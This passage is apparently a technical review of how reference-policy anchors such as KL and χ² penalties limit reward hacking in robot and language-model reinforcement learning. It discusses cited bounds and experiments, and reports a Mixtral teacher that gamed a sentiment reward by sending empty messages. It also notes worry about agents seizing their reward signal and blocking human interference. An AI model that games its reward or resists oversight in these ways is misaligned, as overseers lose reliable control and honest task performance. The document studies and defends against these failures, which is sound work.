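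The same inequality shows that the proxy gain can never exceed √χ². The guarantee is positive only if the gain is more than √(1 − r²) times this maximum, or 44% of it for r = 0.9 and 87% for r = 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks where a better policy exists but the guarantee never becomes positive. In these tasks, following the formula still avoids reward hacking because the learner stays with the reference policy.

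A proxy that omits a rare, severe accident usually has a low correlation with the true reward. Suppose the true reward equals the proxy minus a loss for accidents, which occur in one step in 10,000 independently of the proxy. If the loss is 100 times the proxy's standard deviation, the correlation r is 0.71. If it is 1,000 times, r is 0.10, and the theorem guarantees nothing unless the proxy gain exceeds 99.5% of its maximum. Designers who estimated the correlation from accident-free recordings would get 1.

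Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation and train the policy against it. With g for the standardised proxy gain, their bound on the true improvement is

r·g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

In the first example above, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.25 to 0.40 standard deviations. But the new bound becomes positive at exactly the same point as the older one, so it doesn't apply to any more policies. In their simulations, it did give better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues.

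Both bounds also require that the learner never does anything the reference policy has zero probability of doing. Liu and colleagues note that the true reward for doing so could be arbitrarily bad, because the reference policy's behaviour doesn't constrain it.

### Penalising the average or the sum

Most of the robot anchors described earlier compare action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any such penalty in a very broad class, which includes KL and χ², there is a task where the penalised score improves while the true reward falls below the reference policy's. This seems to conflict with the bound on accidents, which relies on the same kind of action divergence.

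The impossibility result mainly differs from the accident bound by using the average divergence per step instead of the sum over steps. In a simplified version of the construction behind that result, a robot starts in a good state and can slip into a bad one that it cannot leave. The proxy mistakenly assigns the bad state a higher value. The reference policy slips with probability 0.001 per step, and the learner with probability 0.002.

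Each step then has a divergence of 0.0004 nats. The learner stays in the good state for 500 steps on average, so the total divergence is 0.19 nats. If both slipping probabilities are ten times smaller, the divergence per step is also ten times smaller, but the learner stays ten times longer and the total is still 0.19 nats. Laidlaw and colleagues choose the length of the task after fixing the penalty, so they can make the average divergence as small as they like while the learner still spends much less time in the good state than the reference policy does.

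The choice between summing and averaging the divergences has large consequences for a robot. Suppose the reference policy succeeds 80% of the time, a success earns a reward of 1, and the anchor's strength β is 2. A learner that does at least as well as the reference policy on the penalised score can gain at most 0.2 in reward, so its penalty can be at most 0.2. If the penalty is β times the sum of the divergences, the learner's behaviour over the whole attempt diverges from the reference policy's by at most 0.1 nats, and the probability of an accident can rise from 0.0001 to at most 0.023. If the penalty is β times the average over 5,400 actions, the sum can be as large as 540 nats, and 9.2 nats is enough to make that accident certain.

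The summed limit is much tighter than the 7.5 nats calculated earlier for *Learning While Deploying*. That figure allowed for a critic that could be wrong at every chunk. The tighter limit requires the learner to beat the reference policy on the penalised score, measured in actual attempts.

Adding up the divergences does not turn the accident bound into a guarantee of improvement. For a small change of size δ, the score can rise in proportion to δ, while KL divergence grows only with δ². When a change for the worse raises the score this way, a small enough version of it always gains more than a plain KL penalty subtracts, even if the task has a single step. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem avoids this by using the square root of χ², which grows in proportion to δ.

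A penalty on summed action divergence does limit how far occupancy can drift, as measured by KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that when only one sequence of actions leads to each state, as in text generation, the KL divergence between two policies' occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of their action divergences. A robot can reach the same state in many ways, so its state gives less evidence of which policy it is following than its full history does. The occupancy divergence can therefore be smaller than the sum, but never larger.

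### Traffic and insulin

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on actions with penalties on occupancy in several simulations. In one, a policy gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward reflects the patients' health, while the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. The table shows the median true reward from five training runs, in thousands. Values closer to zero are better.

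| Training | Traffic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward without an anchor | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −48.9 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

Every anchor prevented the collapse that happened without one. In traffic, the action penalties also achieved most of the possible improvement, so the impossibility result does not mean that such penalties usually fail. In the glucose simulation, the action penalties did not improve on the reference policy, while the occupancy penalties achieved more than 80% of what training on the true reward did.

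The difference probably comes from how errors accumulate. If a policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every decision, each dose is almost identical, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

Occupancy penalties are harder to apply. No formula gives the occupancy measure of a neural network controlling a complicated system. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the reference policy's, and use its output to estimate the likelihood ratio. This estimate is probably poor for rare events, because the second network is trained on few examples of them.

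What the penalty includes also matters. In traffic, a χ² penalty on states alone gave −2.18, hardly better than the reference policy. Each value in the table comes from the penalty strength that worked best, which designers who cannot observe the true reward would have to guess, though occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

None of the tests used a physical robot or a realistic simulation of one. The other tests covered pandemic policy, a chatbot and a small grid on which a cartoon robot waters tomatoes. The theorem applies to robots in principle, but it is still unclear how well designers could estimate occupancy from camera images and contact forces.

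### When no penalty strength works

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, object that an occupancy anchor may have no good setting, because it has to be weak enough to permit a real improvement and strong enough to block a hack. Suppose the improvement raises the observed reward by 2 and has a divergence of 1, while the hack raises it by 10 and has a divergence of 3. The improvement beats leaving the policy unchanged only if the penalty strength λ is below 2, and it beats the hack only if λ is above (10 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 4, so no value of λ works.

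They checked how often this happens in four small grid worlds. In each, they trained a safe reference policy, a policy that hacks the observed reward, and an "oracle" trained on the true reward. They then calculated whether any λ would rank the oracle above the other two. Comparing occupancies requires some overlap, so they added randomness to the policies. They repeated the experiment for ten training runs and two ways of adding the randomness.

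| Randomness and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded by estimated value, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Graded by estimated value, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random action 5% of the time, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Random action 5% of the time, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Each entry is the percentage of runs in which a suitable λ existed. In more than half of the combinations, no run had one. In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch makes the reward for worthless rocks ten times the reward for diamonds, and no penalty could both discourage the robot from using the switch and allow it to collect diamonds more efficiently.

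This is a serious objection to using an anchor as the only defence against a bad score, but the test is narrow. It ranks only three policies, and an anchored learner might settle on a fourth that avoids the hack and improves somewhat, as happened in the traffic and glucose simulations. The test also requires the best possible policy, while a modest gain may be enough for a factory. Finally, the hacks in its grid worlds have very large rewards, whereas a robot that earns 1 for a seated plug and 0 otherwise can gain at most 1 from a hack.

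### Screening each new experience

Opryshko and colleagues propose checking what the robot learns from, without anchoring it to a reference policy. Their method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), first learns to predict the immediate reward and long-term value of actions from data that contain no hacking. It then treats every new experience (a situation, an action, the reward and what happened next) as something that might corrupt the policy.

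When the reward differs noticeably from the prediction, MCVL trains two copies of the learner for a while, one with the new experience and one without it. It then simulates both resulting policies and scores them with its current predictions, which it holds fixed for the comparison. If the copy that used the experience scores lower, MCVL discards the experience and starts a new attempt. An experience that teaches the robot to press a hidden button for points may fail this check, because the predictions learned earlier give no value to standing at the button.

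If the scores are always within ε of the true performance, accepting an experience makes the forecast policy at most 2ε worse than rejecting it would. The system also never rejects an experience that would improve true performance by more than 2ε. But ε may be large. With a discount factor of 0.99 and simulations of 100 steps, it can reach about 63 times the largest error in predicted reward, plus 0.37 times the largest error in predicted long-term value. The guarantee covers only one experience at a time, so small losses could add up over thousands of accepted ones.

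Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in the four grid worlds and on three simulated robots: a two-jointed arm called Reacher, the four-legged Ant, and HalfCheetah. They added false rewards to each. Reacher, for example, earned 50 extra points for holding its tip in a small region for 15 frames. Ordinary learners exploited these rewards, while MCVL performed about as well as learners trained on the true reward. On the simulated robots, training with MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

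Much of the protection may come from the clean starting data. When the team removed the screening and trained on rewards predicted by a model fitted only to that data, the results matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks. Screening mattered where that model had errors. Without any clean data, MCVL did no better than an ordinary learner.

Using MCVL on a physical arm would be harder. The screening requires simulating what each copy would do, and all but one of the tests used the true dynamics to do so. The screening also happens only after an event and determines only what the robot learns from it, so it cannot prevent the first broken port.

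The method would also miss the unsafe successes common in current robot benchmarks. If a rough insertion and a gentle one both earn a reward of 1, the reward matches the prediction and the check never starts. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot reject behaviour that already has a high value in its own predictions, and describe it as a complement to better reward design.

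## What the reference policy permits in situations nobody demonstrated

Limits on accident probability compare the learner with the reference policy, so they are only as accurate as the reference policy's own probabilities. In situations where operators recorded many examples, those probabilities are based on data. If the robot finds another cable already in the port, and no recording shows this, the reference policy still gives every action a probability, but only by extrapolation.

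The extrapolation can be too wide or too narrow. For a given shift in the robot's average movement, the KL penalty is small if the reference policy's movements vary widely and very large if they hardly vary. An anchor that is too wide therefore allows almost anything, including things no operator would do, while one that is too narrow holds the robot to one guess, even if following it would drive the plug into the other cable.

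### Actions that the recordings do not rule out

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two points close to a third must be fairly close to each other. A learner near the copy can therefore be infinitely far from the demonstrator, as in the earlier example of the copy that sometimes forces a connector. Cohen and colleagues prove this using a demonstrator whose coin never lands heads and a copy whose coin occasionally does.

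A careful copy has to leave heads possible, because no run of tails proves that heads cannot occur. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, give the formula for a copy that starts with all possible demonstrators equally plausible and updates on the recordings. If the demonstrator faced a situation T times and took an action k times, the copy gives that action a probability of

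(k + 1)/(T + A)

where A is the number of possible actions. The table applies this to an action that the demonstrator never took, with ten actions available. The last column is the KL penalty for a learner that always takes it.

| Recordings of the situation | Copy's probability for the action | Penalty for always taking it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.3 nats |
| 30 | 2.5% | 3.7 nats |
| 300 | 0.32% | 5.7 nats |
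| 3,000 | 0.033% | 8.0 nats |

The penalty little more than doubles as the number of recordings grows from 30 to 3,000. Recordings of other situations do not raise it, because this simple copy treats every situation separately. A neural network generalises from one situation to another, but even with plenty of data it may not learn what the demonstrator would avoid in each situation. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns a copy that generalises as well as any predictor could, and it still leaves a gap.

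### How a new event weakens the anchor

Their copy is an idealisation known as Solomonoff induction. Its prediction is a weighted average over every program that might describe how the demonstrator chooses actions. A program n bits long starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more weight. Each recorded action then shifts weight towards the programs that gave it a high probability.

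The proof shows that this average always reserves some probability for a sudden change of behaviour:

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator, and any event that has not happened yet, such as the workshop lights going out during an insertion.

2. Write a new program that imitates the original until the lights go out, and then searches for actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward. The new program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe the event, the reward and the amount of reward to aim for, plus some fixed code. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's.

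3. Until the lights go out, the two programs make identical predictions. No quantity of recordings can change the ratio of their weights.

4. Every program on the list has such a variant. When the lights go out, the reward-seeking variants therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and the copy gives any sequence of reward-seeking actions at least 2^−Δ of the probability that a pure reward-seeker would.

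A learner that seeks reward from that moment on diverges from the copy by at most Δ × ln 2, or about 0.69Δ nats. This bound covers the rest of the robot's working life, because the theorem's divergence is a total over all later steps. The learner can also imitate the copy perfectly until the event, which leaves its whole KL allowance for afterwards.

Cohen and colleagues describe the fixed code as small, with a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. But even 100 characters of ordinary code take 800 bits, or 555 nats, far more than the budget of any anchor meant to keep behaviour familiar. Describing the amount of reward to aim for may also take many bits. So the theorem doesn't show that a budget of, say, 10 nats is too loose for a particular robot. It matters because the penalty doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations or on how long the changed behaviour lasts.

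A reward-seeking policy also doesn't have to be harmful. Cohen and colleagues mainly worry about agents capable enough to take control of their own reward signal and stop people from interfering. A robot arm that earns 1 for each plug it seats might get nearly the maximum reward by inserting plugs reliably and a little roughly.

More demonstrations help only by making simple events familiar. Once the recordings include a power cut, the next unprecedented event needs a longer description. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of an unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the step counter. A robot that has run for 734,912 steps has never reached its millionth, and "the millionth step" is a short description. Even after a trillion steps, some later round number will also have a short description.

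If the description grew as fast as the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, going from a thousand steps of data to a million would add 10 bits, which would raise the safe KL budget by 7 nats. The true growth is eventually slower than that. Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### Why total variation is worse

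Measuring distance by total variation instead does worse even with a perfect copy, as the earlier comparison of accident limits showed. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected score. Moving probability uses up the same amount of the limit whichever action receives it, so the best policy gives all the probability it moves to the highest-scoring actions.

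Take a jammed connector and three possible actions, with a flawed score that slightly favours force.

| Action | Score | Reference | Total variation limit of 0.1 | KL penalty with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back off | 0 | 60% | 50% | 37.9% |
| Wiggle | 0.9 | 39.9% | 39.9% | 62.0% |
| Force | 1 | 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.17% |

The KL-anchored learner ends up 0.1 nats from the reference policy. Its behaviour changes more than the other learner's, but nearly all of the change is more wiggling, which the reference policy already did often. The weakness that Cohen and colleagues found in KL divergence comes from using it with a copy that, for good reasons, gives almost every behaviour some probability.

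### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on a version of the language model Mixtral trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to adjust the teacher's side, with a reward based on how positive a sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies. The unadjusted Mixtral was the reference policy.

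They first tried a fixed KL penalty per token (a word or piece of a word), but could not find a setting that worked. Either the learner discovered a strategy whose reward made the penalty negligible, or the penalty was so strong that learning never started. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for each 256-token conversation. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had a budget of 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it had learned too little.

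The teachers learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to reply with an empty message too, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Only the first few blank exchanges used much of a teacher's KL budget, because after that Mixtral also predicted more empty messages. The 20-nat teachers also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the conversation. The 10-nat teachers did not have enough budget for that and sent empty messages only some of the time.

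GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it preferred each side.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats v. reference | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 4.0% v. 96.0% |
| 10 nats v. reference | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 29.0% v. 71.0% |
| 20 nats v. 10 nats | 17.7% v. 82.3% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

The trained teachers were worse but much simpler. After watching one for a minute, a person could predict the rest of the conversation, but they could not have predicted any of it from reading human conversations alone.

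Doubling the conversation's length with the same divergence budget halved the divergence permitted per token, but empty messages stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. So a small divergence per step is poor evidence of familiar behaviour if a single early change can shape everything after it.

Ten nats correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues suspect, though they did not measure it, that fewer than one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral learned from have a teacher who keeps saying nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained teacher is more than 10 nats from real speakers while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral's imitation of them.

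The experiment confirms that a learner can, with little penalty, steer a predictive model into simple behaviour that its demonstrators would hardly ever show. It does not test the claim that high-reward policies are simple in general. Silence probably maximises the reward in this experiment, but it is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. Cohen and colleagues judged in 2025 that AI systems were still too weak to show the theorised failure precisely.

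### Certainty without data

Earlier work on robot control found the opposite error. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied reference policies that output a normal distribution, with one network predicting both its mean and its variance. In a simulated task where a robotic hand opens a door, the variance fell almost to zero away from the demonstrations, when it should have grown with distance from them. It kept falling as training went on. Behaviour cloning scores the network only on recorded states, so training doesn't correct the variance anywhere else.

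For normal distributions the anchor's penalty is

KL(learner‖reference) = ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − ½

where μ and σ are the learner's mean and standard deviation, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the reference policy's. As σ₀ shrinks, the penalty for a given difference in means grows as 1/σ₀², and so does the force with which training pulls the learner back. With means 0.5 apart, the difference costs 12.5 nats when the reference variance is 0.01 and 125 nats when it is 0.001.

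Rudner and colleagues isolated this effect by fixing the reference policy's average behaviour at 60% of the best possible performance and setting its variance by hand. With smaller variances, the penalty and the training updates became extremely large, and the learner improved slowly or collapsed. Variances below 0.001 produced numbers too large for the computer to handle.

An anchor of this kind is strictest where the reference policy has the least basis for its actions, so the mean it enforces there is a guess. If an arm slips 5 cm sideways, to a position no operator recorded, it may get a confident command to push forward.

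Setting a minimum variance prevents the overflow, but the anchor still pulls towards the same bad guesses. Rudner and colleagues' networks already had such a minimum, and it was not enough to prevent the collapse. They also tried ensembles, in which disagreement between several separately trained networks adds to the variance, but these did not fully prevent it either.

Their solution was a Gaussian process, which compares each new state with every recorded one. With one recorded state and a common choice of similarity measure, the variance at distance d from it is

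1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)

as a share of its maximum, where ℓ sets how far a recording's influence reaches. The variance is zero at the recording, 63% of the maximum at distance ℓ and 98% at 2ℓ.

On the door task, Rudner and colleagues gave several reference policies identical means and changed only the method for calculating the variance. The mean policy alone opened the door about 80% of the time. Learners anchored to policies with neural network variances reached at most 20% and then got worse, while those anchored to the policy with the Gaussian process's variance reached nearly 100%. This is strong evidence that the variance caused the poor performance, though the tests used simulators and exact measurements of the hand and door instead of camera images.

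The repair loosens the anchor wherever data are missing, which Rudner and colleagues intend to encourage exploration there. A simulated hand can flail at a door without harm, but a real one would have the freedom that worries Cohen and colleagues. Correcting false certainty this way therefore brings back the problem of a reference policy that permits too much.

### Diffusion and flow policies

Few current robot policies output a single normal distribution. Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) are diffusion or flow policies, which generate action chunks from random noise and can represent several different motions. These policies can still concentrate probability on a narrow set of actions when their training data doesn't justify it.

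He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place. When they put the cup between those places, the arm followed the recorded motion for one of the neighbouring positions instead of blending the motions. When they showed the cameras pictures of cats and dogs, the policy replayed one or two of its recorded motions almost exactly. They expect much larger datasets to produce real generalisation, so the result applies mainly to policies trained on a few dozen or a few hundred demonstrations.

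Such a policy's output is also a poor guide to whether a situation resembles its training data. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) checked whether three large models varied their actions more on tasks they tended to fail. The correlations between spread and failure were 0.31, 0.14 and −0.29, where 1 would be perfect. The spread mostly reflects variety in the demonstrations, as *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also argues. Disagreement between two separately tuned copies of the same model correlated more strongly with failure, at 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44.

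This result is compatible with the failure of ensembles in Rudner and colleagues' tests, because ranking ten tasks by difficulty requires only that disagreement be higher on the harder ones. An anchor's penalty depends on the variance itself, so a variance that is a hundred times too small makes the penalty a hundred times too large.

None of these studies trained a robot with a KL penalty towards a diffusion or flow policy, so whether the penalty explodes in practice remains open. In theory it can. Römer and colleagues prove that for two flow policies

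KL(P‖R) = ∫ s/(1 − s) × E‖u_P − u_R‖² ds

where s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished chunk), and u_P and u_R are the directions in which each policy moves the partly formed chunk. If each policy always produces the same chunk, and the two chunks are a distance D apart, the expression inside the integral becomes D²s/(1 − s)³ and the total is infinite. A computer that takes ten steps stops at s = 0.9 and gets about 104D², most of it from the last step.

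The squared-distance penalty in Xu and colleagues' cable-plugging system avoids this because it ignores the reference policy's spread. It penalises a given deviation from the VLA's proposal as much in an unfamiliar state as at a port that operators demonstrated for hours, so it neither explodes nor loosens in unfamiliar states.

### Whether the theory applies to robots

No robot runs Solomonoff induction, and a chatbot that falls silent is very different from an arm that handles cables. The theorem also guarantees only that a reward-seeking policy exists within the budget, not that training will find it. Xu and colleagues' small network learned from at most 1,000 attempts and edited a fifth of a second of motion at a time. It is hard to see how such a network could learn to wait for a power cut and then carry out a plan.

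Robot policies can also differ from Mixtral in memory. Mixtral reads the whole conversation and continues whatever pattern it finds, so staying silent added little KL divergence. Suppose a robot loses points for collisions, and training leads it to avoid them by prolonging the pauses that its operators took before opening a drawer. If the reference policy receives only the current image and continues a pause with probability 90% at each chunk, standing still for 240 chunks adds 25 nats of KL divergence. If it also receives its own recent history and gives a long pause a 99.9% probability of continuing, the same behaviour adds 0.24 nats. The chat result should therefore apply best to robot policies with long histories, which some developers are adopting because they copy people more faithfully.

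Robot developers also have a reason to make their reference policies more Bayesian. Wagenmaker and colleagues point out that ordinary cloning can give zero probability to good actions missing from a small dataset, and a robot that starts practising from such a copy may never try them. Their method adds noise to the recorded actions in training, with more noise where an ensemble disagrees. Before practice, the resulting policy performed about as well as an ordinary clone. In three simulated tasks, the robot then practised 1,000 times and learned to pick the best of several proposed actions. Its success rates were 74.2%, 75.0% and 52.4%, compared with 59.4%, 70.3% and 44.8% with ordinary cloning. They measured success, but did not examine which unwanted actions the added noise also made available.

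The coin example does not depend on the idealised theory. It applies to any copy that gives some probability to an action the demonstrator would never take, as almost every policy that adds random noise to its commands does. For robots trained on small datasets, false certainty currently looks like the more likely fault. The theorem is more useful as a warning against expecting better prediction alone to fix the anchor, since even an ideal predictor would give some probability to simple behaviour that nobody had shown it.

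### Asking the demonstrator

An anchor could avoid both errors if the robot handed the decision to a person instead of taking an unfamiliar action or trusting a guess. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that does this. It keeps a weighted list of candidate models of the demonstrator and uses only a top set of them. A model is in the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models ranked level with it or higher. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to it.

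Suppose the top set holds two models of what an operator does with a jammed connector. One predicts backing off 90% of the time and forcing it 10% of the time. The other predicts always backing off. The lower of the two probabilities is 90% for backing off and zero for forcing. These add up to 90%, and the robot asks the operator to act the remaining 10% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues propose anchoring the learner to this pessimistic copy, and the proof that it works takes two lines. If the true demonstrator is in the top set, the lowest probability for any action cannot exceed the demonstrator's own:

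copy(a) ≤ demonstrator(a)

Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

KL(learner‖copy) ≥ KL(learner‖demonstrator)

Any learner within 10 nats of the copy is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, a guarantee that was missing in the coin example. If the demonstrator would never force the connector, the copy gives forcing zero probability, and the learner cannot do it without incurring an infinite penalty. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

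The true demonstrator stays in the top set with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the weight that the true model had at the start. A small α makes the guarantee more reliable but brings more models into the top set, and so more disagreement and more requests for help. If θ is the probability of a request at each step, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

E[Σ θ³] ≤ A × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

with A again the number of possible actions. The sum covers an unlimited number of steps, so requests must become rare eventually.

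The bound is almost useless for predicting how soon the copy's requests for help will become rare. In a small simulation, the copy stood in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with 17 possible actions, about half a million candidate models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. For these settings, the formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In practice, the copy asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which involved a client. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The method can evidently work far better than its guarantee, at least when the list of models is short and includes the true one.

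Real robots meet neither condition. A list of all programs is far too long to compute with, and no shorter list is sure to include a model that matches a human operator exactly. The limit on requests also grows with the number of possible actions, which is infinite for continuous commands.

Taking the lowest probability is also awkward for long action chunks. Suppose two models each predict the 140 numbers of one edit in Xu and colleagues' system with independent normal distributions, and their means differ by only half a standard deviation in each number. The distributions then overlap by 0.3%, so the robot would ask for help 99.7% of the time. *VLAConf* (2026) also notes that mainstream flow-based VLAs do not directly supply comparable action probabilities.

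A faithful version would also block some improvements. If the operators would never have wiggled a connector the way Xu and colleagues' arm learned to, an anchor to the pessimistic copy would have ruled out the wiggling, however well it worked. A robot that asks for help also needs someone to answer and a safe way to wait, which it may not have when it is halfway through pouring hot coffee.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate the top set, but they hesitate to endorse using one where catastrophe is possible. Several networks trained on the same recordings may all make the same mistake, and the two-line proof fails if the true demonstrator would do something less often than all of them predict.

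Less demanding methods also ask for help, but without the guarantee. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) added a Gaussian-process variance to a frozen VLA to measure how far a new observation lies from those in the demonstrations. The most unfamiliar starting situations then went to a stronger policy that stood in for a human helper. On a scale where 0 means choosing which situations to hand over at random and 1 means the best choice possible in hindsight, this method scored about 0.5 across ten simulated tasks, roughly the same as using disagreement between two trained policies.

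Most of that score came from recognising which tasks had few demonstrations. Counting the demonstrations for each task scored 0.52. Within a single task, after the policy had trained on more demonstrations, the best method scored only 0.11. By then, 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeats of the same starting situation, which no measurement at the start could predict. Keller and colleagues got better results within tasks when they altered the camera images or instructions and used a helper trained to cope with such changes.

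## What fails when the anchor is weak or the surroundings change

A robot with a weak anchor may lose the skills it copied before practice teaches it anything better. Developers can make the anchor stronger, but the robot may then keep repeating demonstrated behaviour after a change in its surroundings has made that behaviour wrong.

### Losing a skill

Removing the penalty caused the largest drop in performance in Xu and colleagues' cable-plugging tests. In *OGPO*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw a complete collapse in simulation. They trained a small policy to imitate 100 demonstrations, then trained it further with PPO while penalising the squared distance between its actions and those of a frozen copy. Both policies received the same random noise in each comparison, so the penalty measured changes in the policy rather than chance differences.

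The cloned policy fitted a square nut over a peg in 35% of attempts, and practice with the penalty raised this to 83%. On a longer task called Transport, success rose from 28% to 87.5%. Without the penalty, success on both tasks fell rapidly to near zero in every run.

At its usual setting, PPO itself gives no incentive to make an action more than 20% more likely than it was under the policy that collected the latest data. But this reference policy is updated every round, so the permitted changes add up. On these two tasks, only the fixed reference prevented the collapse. Zou and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty, so their ablation does not show how weak an anchor can be before the skill is lost.

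*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a collapse can happen. It reports more than 100 training runs on an arm that lifts a cube, a four-legged robot that follows joystick commands, and a remote-controlled race car. The starting policies came from simulation, so the critics had learned under slightly wrong physics. When a critic overestimates an action, training makes the policy favour that action. The robot then reaches states where the critic has less data and makes larger mistakes, which distort the next update.

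According to their analysis, the distortion of each policy update is at most proportional to

β_π × qᴹ × e

where e is the critic's current error, q is the share of that error left after one critic update, M is the number of critic updates for each policy update, and β_π is the policy's learning rate. If q is 0.9, updating the policy after every critic update leaves 90% of the error in place, while waiting for 20 critic updates leaves 12%. On all three real robots, training failed to improve the policy when it was as fast as the critic's, and succeeded with M = 20 and a lower learning rate. Slower policy updates can therefore provide some of an anchor's stability without tying the robot to any reference.

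As and colleagues also tested retaining old data, which steadies the critic instead of restricting the policy. In one ablation, mixing equal parts of simulator data and the robot's own data, then phasing out the simulator data over five episodes, made learning substantially faster and steadier. In another, old data made up either 10% or 90% of the mix at the start, and both settings eventually worked. Using more new data early gave better performance but less stable training.

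When the old data were unavailable, the team used the unchanged policy to collect some new data before training. Without this step, the four-legged robot and the car lost performance, but the arm did not. The amount of protection a robot needs evidently varies by task.

### Falls and hard contacts

A robot that has lost a skill may fail harmlessly, by standing still or closing its gripper on air. The experiments above measured only success or reward, so they don't show whether the robots hit anything when their policies failed.

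Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, did count physical failures. Their four-legged robot had to adapt its trotting and jumping to new physics. The starting policy was trained in simulation, not on demonstrations, and was deliberately fragile. They froze its weights and trained only a low-rank addition, which changes each layer's weight matrix from W to W + BA. At rank 1, B has one column and A has one row, so a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 1,024 numbers to train instead of 262,144.

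They also used a safety filter, which switches control to a separate recovery policy when the robot is about to tip too far. The table gives the number of falls, crashes and similar failures per training run, averaged over four runs.

| Training | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, no filter | 14.25 | 69 |
| All weights, with filter | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Rank-1 addition, with filter | 0 | 2 |

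These figures differ from those in the paper's text, which gives 27 failures instead of 17.5 for jumping with the filter, has an unfilled "x" where 69 should be, and reports no failures for the low-rank method. The low-rank method has the fewest failures in both versions. It is unclear whether the failures happened in simulation or on the real robot.

If the table is right, the filter cut jumping failures by three-quarters, and adding the low-rank limit cut the remaining failures by almost nine-tenths. Daneshmand and colleagues did not test the low-rank limit without the filter, so its effect on its own is unknown. They also used different learning rates for the two kinds of training.

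A low-rank limit restricts the form of a change but not its size. At rank 1, a layer's output can shift in only one direction, but multiplying B by 100 makes the shift 100 times larger. The limit may work because most accidental changes do not fit the permitted form. The limit did not slow learning in these tests. Ranks of 2, 4 and 8 did no better than rank 1. In an hour of jumping practice on the real robot, the low-rank method improved the average reward from −19 to −7, while full training with the filter levelled off near −15. All the tests were on flat ground, and rough terrain may need a higher rank.

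Falls usually accompany a loss of skill, but a robot can also become skilled while pressing too hard. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (Dodeja, Biza and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for training a real arm to improve on a cloned policy for inserting a peg with 1 to 2 mm of clearance. At each step, both methods choose between the cloned policy's action and a learner's. IBRL chooses with a critic that starts from random values. Q2RL, the paper's own method, starts from an estimate of how good the cloned policy's actions are and adds a penalty for departing from them.

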